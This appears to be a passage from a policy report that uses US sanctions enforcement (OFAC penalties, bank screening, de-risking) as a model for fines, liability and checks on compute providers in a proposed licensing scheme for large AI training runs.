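Under the law behind most American sanctions, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC set the dollar figure in 2025. It normally rises with inflation every year, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase because a government shutdown left it without the necessary price data (OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). Since April 2024, the government has had ten years to bring a case instead of five.

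OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2017; Appendix A to Part 501 of its regulations) start from a base penalty for each violation, which depends on whether the company reported itself and whether the case is "egregious". According to a summary on JD Supra, OFAC judges egregiousness mainly by whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly and was aware of the conduct. It also considers the harm to the sanctions programme and the company's characteristics, such as its size and sophistication.

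| | Company reported itself | OFAC found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the transaction's value, up to $188,850 | An amount from a fixed schedule, up to $377,700 |
| Egregious | Half the legal maximum | The legal maximum |

The schedule rounds the value of a transaction up in steps. It sets $10,000 for a payment of at least $1,000 but less than $10,000, and $377,700 for any payment of $200,000 or more. If a bank wrongly sends $5,000, the base amount is $10,000 if OFAC discovers the payment and $2,500 if the bank reports it.

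OFAC then adjusts the total. It generally takes off up to 25 percent for a first violation, and 25 to 40 percent for substantial cooperation by a company that did not report itself. It also considers the company's compliance programme and what the company did to fix the problem.

The largest OFAC settlement of 2026 was with Adani Enterprises, an Indian company that bought liquefied petroleum gas from a trader in Dubai. The trader claimed that the gas came from Oman and Iraq, but OFAC concluded that it came from Iran. Because Adani paid in dollars, it caused American banks to process 32 forbidden payments worth $192,104,044, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026). The maximum penalty was twice that value, or $384,208,088. This was also the base amount for the penalty because the case was egregious and Adani had not reported itself.

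*Indian Multinational Settles OFAC Charges for Iran Sanctions Violations* lists the factors that OFAC weighed. Adani had acted recklessly, had helped Iran's energy sector, and was large and sophisticated. In its favour, it had received no OFAC penalty in the previous five years, the gas business brought in less than 1.5 percent of its revenue, and it had cooperated. Adani settled for $275 million, 28 percent below the base amount.

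If OFAC had judged the same 32 payments not egregious, the base amount would have been at most $12.1 million, or $6 million if Adani had reported them itself. A finding of recklessness can therefore affect the penalty far more than any later discount. Interactive Brokers, an American brokerage, reported itself in a case that OFAC judged not egregious. It settled for $11.8 million in 2025, although the maximum penalty could have exceeded $5 billion, according to JD Supra's *OFAC Enforcement Spotlight* (2025).

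Penalty reductions are not automatic. Gracetown, an American company, continued dealings that benefited the Russian oligarch Oleg Deripaska after OFAC had notified it that he was sanctioned. Arnold & Porter's *OFAC Imposes Penalty on Gracetown for Sanctions Violations* (2025) reports that OFAC did not reduce the penalty for the company's cooperation or its clean record.

### Cases that banks remember

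In 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty to moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for sanctioned customers, mainly in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Its staff had removed names from payment messages, as staff at Lloyds had. BNP Paribas paid $8.97 billion to American authorities.

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, agreed in 2023 to pay about $4.3 billion, including $969 million to OFAC. With its senior managers' knowledge, it had matched American customers with traders in Iran and other sanctioned places in more than 1.6 million trades, worth about $706 million. The maximum penalty for every trade would have totalled nearly $600 billion, which no company could pay, so OFAC has to use a good deal of discretion when violations are small and numerous.

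In 2025 GVA Capital, the venture capital firm that managed Suleiman Kerimov's money, received a penalty of $215,988,868. This was almost 11 times the $20 million Kerimov had invested, presumably because the shares were worth far more by the time GVA dealt in them.

The people in these three cases knew what they were doing, but Bank of America's case, settled in October 2026, is closer to an ordinary screening failure. In March 2022 the bank learned that its automated system for routing payments included banks that OFAC had blocked. Mr. Sanctions' *October 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the bank screened the payments but still sent 403 of them, worth $14.3 million, to or through 35 blocked banks. Some got through because the bank's list was out of date, and others because analysts dismissed correct alerts or because a rule meant to hide repeats of false alerts hid real ones.

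The bank's customer screening also gave low or medium priority to alerts in which both the name and date of birth exactly matched a blocked person's. For five weeks in 2023, a vendor's mistake left the bank's list without OFAC's latest changes. The bank did not notice until about a month after another American bank blocked one of the resulting payments.

OFAC counted 475 apparent violations worth $14.8 million in total, judged the case not egregious, and settled for $11,662,930. This was the full base amount, because the bank had answered some of OFAC's questions late or incompletely, but it was less than 1 percent of what the bank paid overall. According to TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration's Anti-Corruption Priorities*, FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty for failures in the bank's anti-money-laundering controls, including $750 million assessed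 by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The U.S. Treasury called the combined action the third-largest penalty in its history.

OFAC brings few public cases, and one or two large ones usually determine the yearly total.

| Year | Public penalties and settlements | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17 | $1.54 billion | Binance, $969 million |
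| 2024 | 12 | $49 million | SCG Plastics, a Thai company, $20 million |
| 2025 | 14 | $266 million | GVA Capital, $216 million |

Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) counted five enforcement actions in 2026 by the time of writing, and the Adani settlement alone exceeded the total penalties for 2025. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, OFAC concentrated in 2025 on "gatekeepers" other than banks, such as private equity funds, property companies and lawyers. A compute provider would fit easily into that group.

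### Monitors, growth limits and lost dollar accounts

A large bank can pay most fines out of a few weeks' profit, but other measures affect its business for years. After BNP Paribas pleaded guilty, New York's financial regulator barred the units most involved from clearing dollar payments through New York for a year. Binance had to accept outside monitors, one for five years, and its chief executive went to prison for four months. *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026) reports that Bank of America must undergo independent reviews and pay a third party to search past transactions for suspicious activity the bank missed.

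Regulators can also stop a bank from growing. In October 2024, Canada's TD Bank pleaded guilty in a money-laundering case and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The OCC also capped the total assets of its two American subsidiaries at $434 billion. The bank loses business for as long as the cap lasts, so managers have a reason to fix the problem quickly.

Losing access to dollars can put a foreign bank out of business. In June 2025 FinCEN restricted three Mexican financial institutions' access to the American financial system over alleged laundering of fentanyl money. One of them, CIBanco, lost its Mexican banking licence within four months.

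A licensing body could impose similar penalties on compute providers. It could forbid a provider to add chips until its checks passed a test, or to accept new customers above the licensing threshold. It could also place inspectors in the company at the company's expense. These measures would work better than fines against the largest providers, because those companies are racing to build data centers and would lose customers during a six-month halt.

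Timing is another reason to prefer them. OFAC settled with Bank of America more than four years after the bank discovered the blocked banks in its system. A fine that arrives four years after an unlicensed training run cannot affect what the developer does with the model in the meantime.

### Do penalties change conduct?

Egan and Heim describe the best-known example of an effective penalty. American banks reported little under the Bank Secrecy Act until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty for failing to report cash transactions. Reporting then rose sharply.

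The fine alone is very unlikely to have frightened banks, because it was small compared with the roughly $1.2 billion in cash shipments that the bank had failed to report. But it came with a criminal conviction and hearings in Congress, and within months the Treasury fined Crocker National Bank $2.25 million for similar failures. In 1986 Congress made money laundering a crime. Banks probably reacted to learning that the government had begun to check, but we cannot separate the effect of the first penalty from that of everything that followed.

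*What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) reviewed studies of corporate crime and found that offending fell most consistently where authorities combined several measures, such as inspections, advice and penalties. It found weaker evidence that punishment alone reduced offending. Few of the studies concern banks, and none can show how well banks would have complied with sanctions without BNP Paribas's $8.97 billion penalty.

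Large fines seem to have made deliberate evasion by big banks rarer. After the BNP Paribas case, most cases about removing names concerned conduct from before 2014. Fines seem to have been less effective against carelessness. Bank of America had strong reason to fear a penalty, but it took until 2025 to find the full extent of a problem it had known about since 2022.

Penalties can also make banks too cautious. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) models a bank that must decide which transactions to report as suspicious. If the fine for missing a criminal is high enough, the bank reports almost everything, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter. Raising the fine further makes enforcement worse. Banks may also turn away lawful customers whose business isn't worth the risk.

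Over-reporting should be a smaller problem for AI training licences, because a provider cannot protect itself by reporting every customer if it can check the register to see which ones are licensed. It could still send the licensing body too many reports about possible inference jobs or split runs, so the heaviest fines should be for failing to check the register rather than for mistaken judgements.

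### What is a training run worth?

For a bank, the value of a transaction is normally the amount of the payment. OFAC's guidelines rely on invoices and similar documents, and if these are inconclusive, OFAC can consider the market value of the goods or services or the economic benefit to the parties. For a training run, these measures produce very different values.

Suppose a developer rents the 20,000 chips from the earlier example for three years at $2 per chip-hour. It trains a model without a licence for the first 145 days, then uses the chips lawfully, and later sells the model for an assumed $5 billion.

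| Starting point for the fine | Value | Maximum at twice the value |
|---|---|---|
| Compute bill for the run | $139 million | $278 million |
| Whole three-year contract | $1.05 billion | $2.1 billion |
| The finished model | $5 billion | $10 billion |

The compute bill is the best basis for fining the provider because it appears on an invoice and measures the service that the provider should have refused. A fine based on the whole contract would also count more than two years of lawful work. The model's value is a poor basis because it may be unknown for years, could be zero if the run fails, and goes to the developer rather than the provider. If a developer owns its chips, there is no bill, but the licensing body could use the market price of the chip-hours.

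Would $278 million be enough? At an assumed profit margin of 20 percent, the provider earns about $28 million from the run, a tenth of the maximum fine. A dishonest provider that cared only about money would therefore come out ahead if the chance of being caught was below 10 percent. More generally, when the fine is twice the bill:

break-even chance of being caught = profit margin / 2

A large training run is difficult to hide from inspectors, so this penalty is probably enough to deter providers. It would not deter the developer, for whom $278 million is less than 6 percent of the model's sale price. The developer's fine should therefore be based on the model's value when that exceeds the compute bill, and the licensing body should be able to bar the developer from using or selling the model.

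When a case is not egregious, OFAC's schedule caps the base amount at $377,700 per violation, which the provider in the example earns from its chips in less than ten hours. The fine therefore depends on the number of violations, and the value of the run hardly matters. The base amount is $377,700 if the run counts as one violation and $54.8 million if each of its 145 days does. If each chip counts as one, the base amount is $200 million, because the schedule sets $10,000 for a single chip's $6,960 share of the bill.

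It is unclear from OFAC's cases how to count violations when a service is continuing. In February 2026, OFAC announced a settlement with an American who had helped manage four Syrian property companies from 2018 to 2021 (OFAC, 2026). The $3,777,000 settlement equals $188,850 for each of the 20 apparent violations OFAC counted, which is half the standard maximum per violation.

The same month, IMG Academy, a Florida boarding school, agreed to pay $1.72 million for enrolling two students whose parents were on the SDN list for supporting a drug trafficking organisation. The parents signed yearly contracts and paid tens of thousands of dollars per student each year between 2018 and 2022, according to the National Law Review. Tuition for both students cannot have exceeded about $1 million, so the settlement was larger than the tuition the school received.

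A licensing law should itself define what counts as one violation. Counting each day of a run as a separate violation is sensible because the fine then grows until the provider stops the run.

### When the customer lies

Strict liability seems harshest when the provider was deceived. Suppose the customer in the example holds a valid licence but secretly lets a banned developer direct the run. Under strict liability, the provider could be penalised even if it didn't know about the developer, whereas the "knowledge" standard in the November 2026 remote-access rule would require that it knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

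| What the provider did | Strict liability, as OFAC applies it | Export-control "knowledge" standard |
|---|---|---|
| Made every reasonable check and found nothing odd | A violation, but probably a warning or a reduced fine | No violation |
| Forgot to ask who would direct the run | A violation, probably not egregious | Probably no violation |
| Noticed the banned developer's staff using the accounts and asked no questions | A violation, probably egregious | A violation, since it consciously disregarded the facts |
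| Knew about the arrangement | An egregious violation and possibly a crime | A violation and possibly a crime |

The standards differ most for the careless provider in the second row. Under the knowledge standard, the licensing body would have to prove that the provider deliberately avoided asking about a licence, which is hard to do. Strict liability removes the need for that proof and gives every provider a reason to ask.

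If the honest provider in the first row reports the run as soon as it discovers the deception, and OFAC's method treats the run as one violation, the base penalty is at most $188,850, which the provider could easily bear. But if each of the 145 days counts as a separate violation, the base penalty is $27.4 million, nearly all the provider's profit from the run. Strict liability and daily counting are each reasonable, but together they could ruin a small provider that did nothing wrong.

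It would be fairer to use both strict liability and a fault standard. A provider should be strictly liable if it fails to look up the licence or to stop a run when the licence ends, because it can always do both. If the customer lied about who was directing the run or would receive the model, the provider should be liable only if it knew, ignored warning signs or failed to ask the questions that the law required.

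The Adani case suggests how a regulator might judge ignored warnings. Adani held certificates of origin that looked valid. But according to Sidley's *Office of Foreign Assets Control Stresses Thorough U.S. Sanctions Diligence* (2026), third parties had raised concerns at least four times, the price was suspiciously low, and the port named in the first shipment's papers had no equipment for exporting fully refrigerated gas. The law firm considers some other signs, such as patterns in the ships' transponder data, harder to spot. A compute provider would need a published list of the signs it had to investigate to know in advance how much checking was enough.

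A developer that lies to a compute provider should face a larger fine than the provider, because the developer knew the truth. OFAC pursued Adani for causing American banks to process forbidden payments, although Adani was not a bank and had no American office involved in the purchases. A licensing law could similarly make it an offence for a developer to cause a provider to host an unlicensed training run.

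## What bank screening achieves and what it costs

Banks spend heavily on screening to avoid fines, and how much the public benefits depends on what counts as success. Success could mean that banks stop listed people, that those people lose access to finance, or that the rules achieve their wider aims. These need separate assessment because a bank can block every payment to a listed arms dealer while a cousin collects the money elsewhere, and the war may last just as long even if the dealer loses every bank account.

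### Do banks stop listed people?

Regulators test sanctions screening by running listed names through banks' own software. Sweden's financial regulator, FI, tested 19 banks, and none of their systems found every name. In Finland, FIN-FSA (2026) found that most systems recognised names spelled as on the official list, but several did much worse with altered spellings. It rated seven firms' customer screening and five firms' payment screening as good on altered names. The software vendor Lucinity's *What Does the FIN-FSA Review On Sanctions Screening Mean For Finnish Banks* gives the total number of firms reviewed as 17.

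Such tests cover only the software. In *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022) tested how people respond. They emailed law firms, accountants and company-formation agents, asking for a shell company or a corporate bank account. Some emails used the names of six Russian officials under sanctions over the death of the lawyer Sergei Magnitsky, with only the middle initial changed. Every result on the first page of a Google search linked these names to the case or the sanctions. Other emails were written as if from people in Australia, New Zealand and Britain who were on no sanctions list. They did not email banks, because deceiving a bank in this way is a crime in the countries concerned.

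The table gives the results for countries that had Magnitsky sanctions.

| | Unlisted name, 2019–20 | Sanctioned name, 2019–20 | Unlisted name, May 2022 | Sanctioned name, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 3,552 | 236 | 555 | 579 |
| No reply | 75.6% | 77.5% | 68.1% | 84.5% |
| Refusal | 13.0% | 13.6% | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Asked for proper identification | 6.9% | 4.7% | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| Did not ask for it | 4.1% | 4.2% | 7.4% | 3.3% |

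In the first round, the firms treated sanctioned officials much like anyone else. By May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, far fewer firms answered them. The sanctions law had not changed, and firms in countries without Magnitsky sanctions also became warier, so the war and its publicity probably caused most of the drop. The drop was larger in countries that had those sanctions, which suggests that a ban works better when people are paying attention to it.

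Even in 2022, about one in five firms that answered a sanctioned name did not ask for proper identification. Emails are free, so a sanctioned official could keep writing to firms. At that rate, 21 emails gave an even chance of at least one such reply, only five more than before the war. A bank would still have to accept the new company as a customer.

### What listing does to the people listed

Governments often report how much money they have frozen. According to OFAC's *Terrorist Assets Report* for 2019, the United States had blocked about $63 million linked to terrorist organisations, or roughly $39,000 for each of the 1,626 people and groups on its main terrorism list. It had blocked another $200 million linked to Iran, Syria and North Korea. NK News' *US blocks more than $31 million in North Korean assets* (2021) put North Korea's part at $31.69 million in 2020. The British total rose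 from £24.4 billion to £37 billion in the year to April 2025, according to OFSI. The UK government puts the Russian state assets frozen in the G7 and allied countries at about €260 billion.

The amount frozen depends more on whom governments list than on how well banks screen. A central bank keeps its reserves in large, known accounts, while terrorist groups have little reason to keep money in New York banks. A low total may mean that banks missed the money or that listed people avoided the banks, which was the aim of the sanctions. The total can also fall when courts award frozen money to victims of terrorism.

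OFAC argues that sanctions have effects far beyond the money frozen, because a public listing deters supporters and forces a group to spend time finding new ways to move money. The best support for this comes from comparing listed companies with similar unlisted ones, as *Measuring Smartness* (Ahn and Ludema, 2016), a working paper for the US State Department, did for the 2014 sanctions on Russia. Relative to its peers, the average sanctioned company lost about a third of its revenue, more than half of its asset value and a third of its employees. Banks' refusals caused only part of these losses, since suppliers and customers also left.

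Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch's *Freeze!* (2023) found that banks in Germany reduced their business with sanctioned countries, but some of their foreign offices in places with looser controls increased it. A cloud company with data centers in several countries could similarly move an unlicensed customer to a country with looser controls.

### Wider aims and Pol's 0.1 percent

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared Russia's economic growth with an estimate of what it would have been without the events of 2022. GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) reports that growth was about 6 percentage points lower than expected in 2022, but not statistically different from expected in 2023 or 2024. The estimate cannot separate the effects of sanctions from those of the war. US agencies had also set no measurable targets, so they could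 not say how close they were to success. These findings don't show that banks screen badly, because Russia can still sell oil to willing buyers even if banks refuse every listed Russian.

The harshest criticism of banks concerns their checks for money laundering. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) concludes that the rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times what the authorities recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind this conclusion: criminals make about $3 trillion a year, the authorities intercept $3 billion, and businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

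Other estimates are higher but still low. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities probably seized about 0.2 percent of laundered money, and in 2016 Europol put confiscations in the EU at about 1.1 percent of criminal profits.

Pol concedes that the data are "poorly validated" and the findings cannot be definitive, in a passage quoted in The Jolly Contrarian's *Anti-money laundering*. The $3 trillion figure is especially doubtful because criminals do not report their earnings. Defenders of the rules could also argue that seizing money is only one of their purposes. The rules may discourage some crimes, make laundering more expensive and give the police evidence for other cases. The $3 billion figure includes none of these benefits, but nobody has measured them well either. Pol quotes Levi, Reuter and Halliday, who found in 2018 that the official evaluations bore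 little resemblance to what social scientists would call an evaluation.

Pol's figure concerns money from criminals whom the bank has to discover. It provides almost no evidence about screening against a sanctions list, which names the people to refuse. For compute providers, the figure is a reason for caution about searching customers' activity for hidden training runs, but much less so about looking up a licence number.

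### The bill

The most commonly quoted figure for the cost of compliance, $274 billion a year, comes from a survey published by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software. It is an estimate for 2022 and covers all work against financial crime, not just sanctions screening. The company's next worldwide estimate was $206 billion. Banks are unlikely to have cut their spending by a quarter in a year, so the difference probably comes from how the estimates were made.

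Official figures are narrower but more reliable. In 2020 GAO examined 11 American banks and found that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act had cost them between about $14,000 and $21 million each in 2018. This was about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. These figures also don't list sanctions screening separately, and its cost would be hard to isolate because banks often use the same staff and software for screening and for Bank Secrecy Act compliance.

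### Lawful customers turned away

Screening can also harm lawful customers, because a bank may drop a whole category of them rather than assess each one, a practice known as de-risking. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments rose, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Banks withdrew most from countries with weak government and poor controls on illicit money. Pacific island states, which already had few banks, were among the worst affected.

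Banks drop customers partly for fear of penalties, but the US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking named profitability as the main factor, ahead of reputation, unclear rules and sanctions. The customers most affected were small money transmitters, charities working in dangerous places, and foreign banks with few transactions.

Banks more often delay charities' transfers than refuse to serve them, but a delay can still leave a clinic without fuel. In a 2017 survey of 305 American charities working abroad, Eckert, Guinane and Hall found that two-thirds had trouble with their banks. The usual complaints were slow transfers, higher fees and demands for extra documents, and only 6 percent had lost an account.

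Small countries also lose trade. In *Broken Relationships* (2023), Borchert, de Haas and colleagues studied companies in emerging Europe whose banks had lost their foreign correspondent banks. The companies exported less, replaced only part of the lost exports with domestic sales, and employed fewer people.

Governments have tried to limit the damage. OFSI reissued a general licence in 2024–25 for correspondent banking and personal remittances, to help people who were not sanctioned. In February 2025 FATF changed its standards to encourage simpler checks on low-risk customers. President Trump's August 2025 order on "fair banking" addressed a different complaint, that American banks refuse people for their politics or religion. Finland's FIN-FSA surveyed the effects of de-risking and the availability of basic banking services in 2025. These measures mostly encourage banks to be more reasonable,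 but they do not make poor customers in risky countries more profitable to serve.

### Which developers a provider would refuse

A licence check would cost very little relative to the business it covers. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs about $14 million at 40 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. If an employee spent a full 40-hour week on the check, at an assumed $150 an hour, it would cost $6,000, or 0.04 percent of the cost of the run. A bank could not spend that long checking a charity's $5,000 transfer, because the check would cost more than the amount transferred.

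Low checking costs would not prevent de-risking, however, because the provider also considers what a mistake would cost. Suppose the regulator punishes a missed run by forbidding the provider to take new customers for six months, and this costs it $200 million. At a 20 percent margin, the provider earns $2.8 million from a start-up's run just above a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and $28 million from a large developer's run of 10<sup>26</sup>. It should refuse any order for which:

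chance of a violation > profit from the order / cost of a violation

The provider would accept at most 1.4 percent doubt about the start-up and 14 percent about the large developer. It would therefore turn away a start-up it was 98 percent sure about and accept a large developer it was only 87 percent sure about. The public would want the opposite, since the larger run is probably more dangerous. Universities would be in the same position as the start-up.

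A fine set as a multiple of the compute bill avoids this distortion, because it shrinks with the order. Growth limits do not shrink in this way, so a regulator should reserve them for providers that skipped the lookup or ignored a clear warning. To help customers just below the threshold, the licensing body could give them a letter confirming that their project needs no licence, and the provider could rely on it.

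A provider that trains its own models could also turn away a rival and say it was being careful. If providers had to report every refusal, the licensing body could check whether they refused competitors more often than other customers of similar size.

### How many misses are tolerable?

A bank that stops 95 percent of the payments meant for a listed person keeps most of the money from them, but a developer turned away by 19 providers can still train the whole model with the twentieth. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent.

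| Share of attempts stopped | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 64% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |
| 99.95% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1% |

To keep the risk that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds to 1 percent, providers would have to stop 99.95 percent of attempts. No bank has shown a rate close to this, and proving it would take about 6,000 test orders without a failure.

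Providers could more easily reduce the number of attempts a developer gets. The officials in the email experiment could keep writing to firms because no firm told the next one about them. If providers immediately report refused orders to the register, a developer may get two or three attempts instead of 20.

A long run also gives the provider more than one chance to notice that it is unlicensed. Suppose each weekly review has a 20 percent chance of exposing an unlicensed run. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes 20 weeks on 20,000 chips, so the provider would have about a 1 percent chance of missing it every time (0.8<sup>20</sup>), and would find it after about five weeks on average. This holds only if each review can find something the last one missed, and a false owner who fooled the provider in the first week will probably still fool it in the twentieth.

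Discovering a breach is also useless unless someone acts on it. According to the FCA, British financial firms took an average of 116 days in 2025 to report a possible sanctions breach after identifying it. In that time, the 20,000 chips would perform 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, four-fifths of the run.

### Is it enough to make evasion slow and expensive?

Many sanctions officials would say a success rate is the wrong test. Sanctions rarely stop a determined government, but they make it pay more and wait longer. The best evidence comes from export controls on Russia rather than from bank screening. GAO reports that Russia pays on average more than twice as much for microelectronics as it did before it invaded Ukraine. The US Commerce Department estimated that Russia was unable to import $5 billion of the critical goods it probably wanted in 2023. Russia still gets many of these goods, mostly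 through China, and when the authorities sanction one intermediary, another takes its place.

Applied to compute, the argument is that an unlicensed developer who finishes a year late does much less harm, because licensed developers will have stronger models by then and governments will have had time to prepare defences. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. Rahman estimated that training with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on scattered small sites would roughly triple the cost. If the halving continues at the same rate, a developer who cannot afford that increase has to wait about 13 months for the cost to come back down.

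But a developer with enough money does not have to wait. Rahman estimated the hardware for that run at $31 million, which many companies and almost any government could afford. Delay also helps little against a model that nobody can control, unless someone uses the extra year to learn how to control it. Raising the cost is therefore a reasonable aim for smaller runs by developers short of money. For the largest runs, a licensing system has to stop nearly every attempt, which is likely only if few companies have enough chips and all of them check licences.
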